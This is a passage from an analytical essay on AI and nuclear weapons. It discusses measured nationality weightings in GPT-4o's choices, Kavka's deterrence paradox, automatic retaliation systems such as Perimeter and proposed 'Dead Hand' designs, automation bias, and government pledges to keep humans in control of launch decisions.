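Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure that weight directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, including some that saved the lives of different numbers of people from different countries. They fitted a curve to the answers to estimate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. If an American government adopted that weighting, its *w* for Japanese people would be 10, the reverse of national partiality.

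The ten-to-one ratio depends heavily on the method. GPT-4o had to pick one of two outcomes, so it could not answer that all lives matter equally. Breaking ties in favour of one country would explain a preference when the numbers were equal, but not a willingness to give up ten lives for one. However, the ratio came from the fitted curve, not from a statement by GPT-4o, so a different curve could have produced a different ratio.

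Wider evidence also suggests that such answers are unstable. Jensen and colleagues cite studies of opinion surveys in which models' answers changed with the wording and format, and became closer to random when researchers shuffled the options. They recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options and checking whether the list leaves out an answer the model would otherwise give. They also cite an evaluation based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. This result is another reason not to assume that GPT-4o's apparent preference for Japanese over American lives would carry over to military advice, although favouring a government in a diplomatic dispute is not the same as valuing its citizens' lives more.

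We can't conclude that models value the lives of different nationalities at fixed ratios, or that they value them all equally. A government that wanted to use a model to compare military plans could test it on those plans by swapping only the names of the countries where people would die and checking whether the recommendation changed. If it did, the model would be weighting lives by nationality in a way that nobody in the government had chosen. But a model that ignored all foreign deaths would pass this test, so the government would also have to vary the number of foreign deaths and check whether that changed the recommendation.

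## Automatic retaliation and human control of nuclear weapons

A government could let a machine fire nuclear weapons, rather than only advise on their use. The main attraction is that automatic retaliation would be a more believable threat than retaliation that depends on a leader's decision. After an enemy has destroyed her country, a surviving leader might refuse to retaliate, because killing the enemy's population would not bring anyone back. An enemy who expects her to refuse has less reason not to attack.

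### Kavka's paradox

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation, N, with one superpower rival. N's only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is to threaten nuclear retaliation. N is confident that a sincere threat will work, but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. N also knows that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the rival attacked anyway. Retaliation would punish the rival's leaders and keep them from dominating the world after the war, but it would kill many millions of innocent people in the rival's country and in others, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

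Kavka concluded that N may be right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the seemingly obvious principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour happens never to insult him again. Kavka replied that deterrence is a special case. Most intentions matter because they lead to the intended act, but an intention to retaliate also influences the enemy, and if it deters an attack, N never has occasion to retaliate. N's leaders can form this intention without any desire to kill, and it may save millions of lives. Kavka admitted that few real situations would fit his description exactly, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

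But N's leaders might not be able to form the intention to retaliate. A rational and good person who knows that she will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate cannot sincerely plan to do it. She can promise herself that she will, but the promise gives her no reason to kill millions of people when the time comes. To form the intention, she would have to become a worse person, perhaps through re-education that left her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka thought it might even be right for her to try to change in this way, and he noted that we would probably admire her most if she tried sincerely and failed.

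The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt an intention for its effects, it is also rational to act on that intention. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, agreed with Kavka. Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if something guarantees that the threat will be carried out. Such a guarantee is a *precommitment*, which binds someone in advance to an act they would have reason not to perform when the time comes.

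Kavka mentioned two precommitments that strategists had considered. A state can hand control of its weapons to people known to want revenge, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. With the machine, N's leaders would not need the re-education. They would have a good reason to switch it on, because it deters attack, and no one would later have to order retaliation despite having conclusive reasons not to.

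### The doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. Sensors across the United States would send signals to a computer, which would set the device off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil. A rival who believed in the machine could not hope that the United States would hesitate or show mercy. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter on the appeal of such a machine: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

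Kahn opposed building the doomsday machine. He objected that one failure would kill too many people and that nobody could control the machine when it mattered. He then asked how many people Americans would risk to protect themselves from a surprise attack, if they would not risk all three billion people then alive.

An American could reject Kahn's doomsday machine out of self-interest, since it would kill Americans too. But if it never malfunctioned and went off only after an attack had already killed every American, it would harm no Americans and might still deter the attack. A government that counted only its own citizens' welfare would have no objection to it. Most people would still be horrified, and their reason would have to be that it would kill everyone else.

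### Whether a machine removes the wrongful intention

Some critics of deterrence, many of them religious, condemn it because it requires people to be ready to commit mass murder. *Deterrence and Deontology* (McMahan, 1985) sets out their argument in three steps. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence threatens. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do something wrong. And a credible deterrent requires somebody to have that intention. McMahan opposed deterrence, but he thought this was a bad argument against it.

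Automation seems to avoid the third step. McMahan pointed out that even a president who was secretly bluffing would need officers who meant to obey an order to fire. A machine could replace the officers as well. A government that wanted no one to have that intention might therefore automate its whole arsenal.

Automating retaliation would not excuse it, because whoever switches the machine on already intends it to kill people if an attack comes. The landowner in Parfit's example likewise cannot excuse himself by saying that he was asleep when his man-trap maimed the child. Automation also removes the chance that somebody will decide not to retaliate, which is why it makes the threat more credible. A leader who sincerely means to retaliate may find, with her own cities in ruins, that she cannot give the order, and millions of people would live as a result.

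The owner of a retaliation machine could reply that he wants only to deter the enemy and hopes the machine will never fire, but a leader who keeps the decision for herself could say the same. Kavka's point was that she can intend to retaliate without wanting to. Kavka also distinguished two kinds of risk. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger risks killing someone by accident, while a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks becoming someone who kills on purpose. The machine's owner runs the driver's risk because its sensors may fail. He avoids the youth's risk only because he has already made the deliberate choice to retaliate.

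McMahan thought the critics were wrong to focus on intentions at all. He imagined two countries that face the same nuclear-armed enemy. The leaders of Sinceria firmly intend to retaliate. The leaders of Incertia believe that such an intention is wrong, so they have deliberately left the question undecided. The enemy senses their doubt and is more likely to attack them, and under attack they might well fire. Incertia is therefore more likely than Sinceria to use nuclear weapons, yet the critics' argument condemns only Sinceria, which McMahan called absurd.

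McMahan proposed instead that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong for citizens to support a policy that carries such a risk in their name. Much worse consequences from following this principle could outweigh it. McMahan did not discuss machines, but his principle easily applies to them. A machine that fires by mistake kills as many people as a general who fires in revenge, and citizens who authorised the machine share the responsibility. Its owner may still argue that it makes nuclear war less likely. By McMahan's principle, the best retaliation machine would be a convincing fake, which could deter an enemy without any risk of firing, as long as the enemy did not discover that it was fake.

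### Counting the people outside the quarrel

Kavka's paradox depends on N counting the welfare of people outside it. If N counted only its own people, retaliation would harm nobody who mattered, and N would have no conclusive reason against it. But Kavka also required that retaliation do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less. If retaliation might starve billions of people or destroy humanity, it could be far worse than the loss of N, and Kavka's argument would not show that N may intend to retaliate. N could still defend the threat if it made an attack unlikely enough, but it would have to take into account the remaining chance of retaliation and all the harm retaliation could do.

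Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state faces a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack in the next decade. The attack would kill 100 million of its citizens, and smoke from their cities would starve a billion people in third countries. The state's leader would retaliate in half of cases, and smoke from the enemy's cities would starve another billion. A machine would always retaliate, which would make an attack less likely. But it would have a 0.1 per cent chance of firing on a false alarm, and the enemy would then fire back.

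| | A leader decides | Machine cuts the chance of attack to 0.8% | Machine cuts the chance of attack to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among citizens | 1 million | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Expected deaths in third countries | 15 million | 18 million | 12 million |

In the middle column, the machine saves 100,000 citizens in expectation and kills 3 million more people in third countries. The state would adopt it only if it gave each of those people less than a thirtieth of the weight of a citizen. The two groups' interests diverge once deterrence fails. By then the citizens have lost almost everything, so retaliation hardly changes their position, but it can double the number of people who starve in third countries. People there benefit from the chance that the leader will not retaliate, which the machine removes.

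In the last column, though, the machine is better for both groups. The enemy's citizens are worse off, since the chance that their cities burn rises from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, but total expected deaths still fall. A wide moral scope can allow automatic retaliation in principle, as it can allow deterrence, but it requires a larger reduction in the chance of attack to justify the machine. In this example, citizens gain if the chance of attack falls below 0.9 per cent, but people in third countries gain only if it falls below 0.65 per cent. Later generations would need an even larger reduction if burning both sides' cities was much more likely to cause permanent collapse than burning one side's.

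### Testing the threat on British MPs

Whether automation would deter much better than a human threat depends partly on how people react, which Schwartz and Horowitz tested in three experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other Russia's artificial intelligence would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile or deployed aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

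In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one version. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher if NATO crossed Putin's line. They also put the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line was 20 per cent with the automatic system and 10.9 per cent without it. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version.

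Schwartz and Horowitz worried that they had made the contrast too stark by stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped this wording for a second experiment with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Participants again found the automatic threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

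In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automatic threat, since nobody can bargain with a machine. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that voters would more readily accept an unprecedented automatic threat as a reason for backing down.

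The MPs' answers are the most important because politicians would make the decision. Their answers do not support the claim that automation makes a threat more believable, but they do suggest that it can make leaders more cautious for some other reason. Participants in the experiments were told that the machine was switched on, but a real government would have to convince its enemy of this. Nobody asked the participants what a launch would do to third countries.

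Putin was also using the threat to protect a conquest. A machine that makes threats more effective would help an aggressor as readily as a state defending itself. If one state gained a bargaining advantage this way, its rival would have a reason to build a machine too. Both would then lose much of that advantage, and the rest of the world would live with the risk that either state's sensors might fail. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the decision whether to arm.

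### Perimeter and a proposed American counterpart

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built something like an automatic system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". It may still exist in some form. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once somebody had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it could not, the leaders were presumed dead, and the system passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

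Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic, because people activated it and another person could decide not to fire. That official would have faced the clearest case of Kavka's problem, believing that his government was dead and that nothing he did could save it. Perimeter also differed from Kahn's machine in that the Soviet government kept it secret, so it could hardly have made Soviet threats more credible to Americans. But it may have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire on an uncertain warning, by assuring them that somebody would retaliate after their deaths. People in third countries would have been safer as a result, though they would have suffered if the sensors had wrongly detected an attack and the official had wrongly decided to fire.

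Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed that the United States develop a system of its own. They argued that the American command system dates from when missiles launched from deep inside Soviet territory gave the president time to react. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI might now leave too little time to make a considered decision and transmit it. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response according to decisions made in advance. They repeated the argument five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's nuclear expansion.

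The proposal's greatest advantage is that people would make the decision in peacetime. Officials with months to prepare could consult climate scientists and rule out attacks that would cause a famine abroad, which a president with ten minutes to decide could not do. But they would have to foresee the circumstances in which the plan would be used. A plan for answering a Russian attack might be disastrous if the explosion that triggered it was an accident at an American base or a third country had fired the missile.

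O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. One reason to agree with him is that submarines at sea can survive an attack and retaliate days later, so an American president does not need a machine to decide within minutes. The speed of an attack matters most to a state that must fire before the enemy's missiles land. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the speakers similarly argue that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. A state that relies on minimum deterrence might also worry more about losing its weapons or its leaders in a first strike.

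Submarine crews could still lose contact with their government, so each British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the British state. The letters may order them to retaliate or not to, and the enemy cannot know which. This makes retaliation a less credible threat than it would be under an automatic system, but it leaves people in other countries with a chance that the commanders will not fire.

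An automatic system could also fail in ways that a letter could not. A hacker might make it fire, perhaps to get two of his enemies to destroy each other. Nobody has data from real nuclear wars to train it on, a problem Wiener had warned about with learning machines. Computers also make mistakes faster than people can correct them, and a city destroyed by mistake would not recover. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market later recovered.

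### What Petrov added

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz note that if he had reported one, the Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation. Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more.

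Petrov knew something about how a nuclear war would start that the designers had not built into the warning system. This is a strong argument for keeping a person who can question its warnings. His decision is weaker evidence that a person would consider the welfare of people in other countries. Even if he had cared only about Soviet citizens, he would have wanted to avoid a mistaken attack, because the United States would have retaliated. A real attack would be a better test, because there would be no error to catch, and an officer who held fire would probably do so for the sake of people abroad.

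One success is also weak evidence of how often people would judge correctly. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a study of pilots who said that they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator, they trusted one anyway, and afterwards they told the researchers that there had been other evidence when there had been none. Psychologists call this tendency *automation bias*. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports evidence of it from a simulated crisis like Petrov's, in which an AI system warned participants that an enemy attack was likely. Officers who trust a system because it has always been right may be least prepared for it to be wrong.

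A person also needs time to doubt. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, includes the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the feared risks to stability, along with accidents and the loss of human "firebreaks" that slow escalation. A president may have only a few minutes between hearing of an attack and the moment when missiles start to land. If an AI system has chosen which data she sees and which options she considers, she may make the final decision without controlling much of what led to it. P. W. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that the fear of machines launching weapons has distracted researchers from more realistic threats. (He is a defence analyst, not the philosopher Peter Singer.)

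Even a person with plenty of time to decide may believe that only his own nation counts. An officer who has sworn to defend his country might think he has no right to spare the enemy for the sake of people in countries outside the war, such as Peru. In the war game Sagan described, senior American officials had time to discuss their choice and still preferred a nuclear strike on Belarus. Many participants in the experiments about Iran wanted revenge, a motive a machine would not have.

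Human control therefore does not guarantee restraint. Its advantage is that a person can refuse to launch for a reason nobody foresaw, though a person can also launch for such a reason. A government could reduce that danger by letting both software and officers block a launch, but only officers start one. For example, software could reject an order based on a single sensor, and officers could still refuse an order the software accepted. This would make retaliation somewhat less certain, and so might weaken deterrence. It would also help protect people in countries outside the conflict, because a mistaken launch would have to pass two checks.

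### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary of the meeting also recorded this. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but they did not say how either would show that it was keeping its word. Britain and France have gone further in one respect, saying that people will remain in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which covers the information leaders receive as well as the order to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no comparable pledge.

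On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons until states eliminate the weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will not on their own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

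Several of the nine had already promised not to let machines launch their weapons, so these votes do not mean that all nine want that. The United States said it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted on the same day, because it feared "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It had voted for a similar text in 2024. This is an objection to UN supervision, and a government could hold it while keeping its own weapons under human control. Japan, which abstained on the nuclear resolution in committee, said it had weighed AI's opportunities against its risks (TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*).

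The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents, hold talks on AI in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a less specific account, reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control,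 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

In December, the parties to the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons also urged nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

### What the promises leave undefined

The 2024 wording might permit something close to Kahn's machine, because a president who switched it on could say that a human had already decided to use nuclear weapons if a certain condition was met. The General Assembly's wording is stricter because it would not let a system begin the decision on its own. Perimeter could probably satisfy both, since the official in the bunker would have made the final decision, even though he would have known little beyond the sensor readings. Giving a president three minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would also satisfy both.

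Bessent's version also covers conventional operations, but he did not say which operations count as "major" or what a human must do to be "involved". An AI system might disable a rival's early-warning radar in a cyberattack that nobody considered major. The rival could mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike.

The governments also did not explain how anyone would check secret software that a state can easily change. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up". States could still strengthen the promise without sharing code by saying how many people must agree to a launch, requiring evidence from two independent kinds of sensor, and announcing that they would not fire before a nuclear weapon had exploded on their territory. A rival could not verify all of this, but it could watch some of the exercises in which crews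 practised it.

The promises also don't specify whose losses the person in control must count. The General Assembly recalled in its preamble that states should ensure that "the survival of humankind is not endangered", but its demands cover only who controls the weapons. A president could personally order an attack that starved a billion people in uninvolved countries without breaking any of these commitments. To give those people some protection, governments could require every nuclear war plan to estimate deaths in third countries, and have their leaders read the estimates before a crisis. A leader who had read them could still order the attack, but she could not later claim that automation had left her no time to learn whom it would kill.
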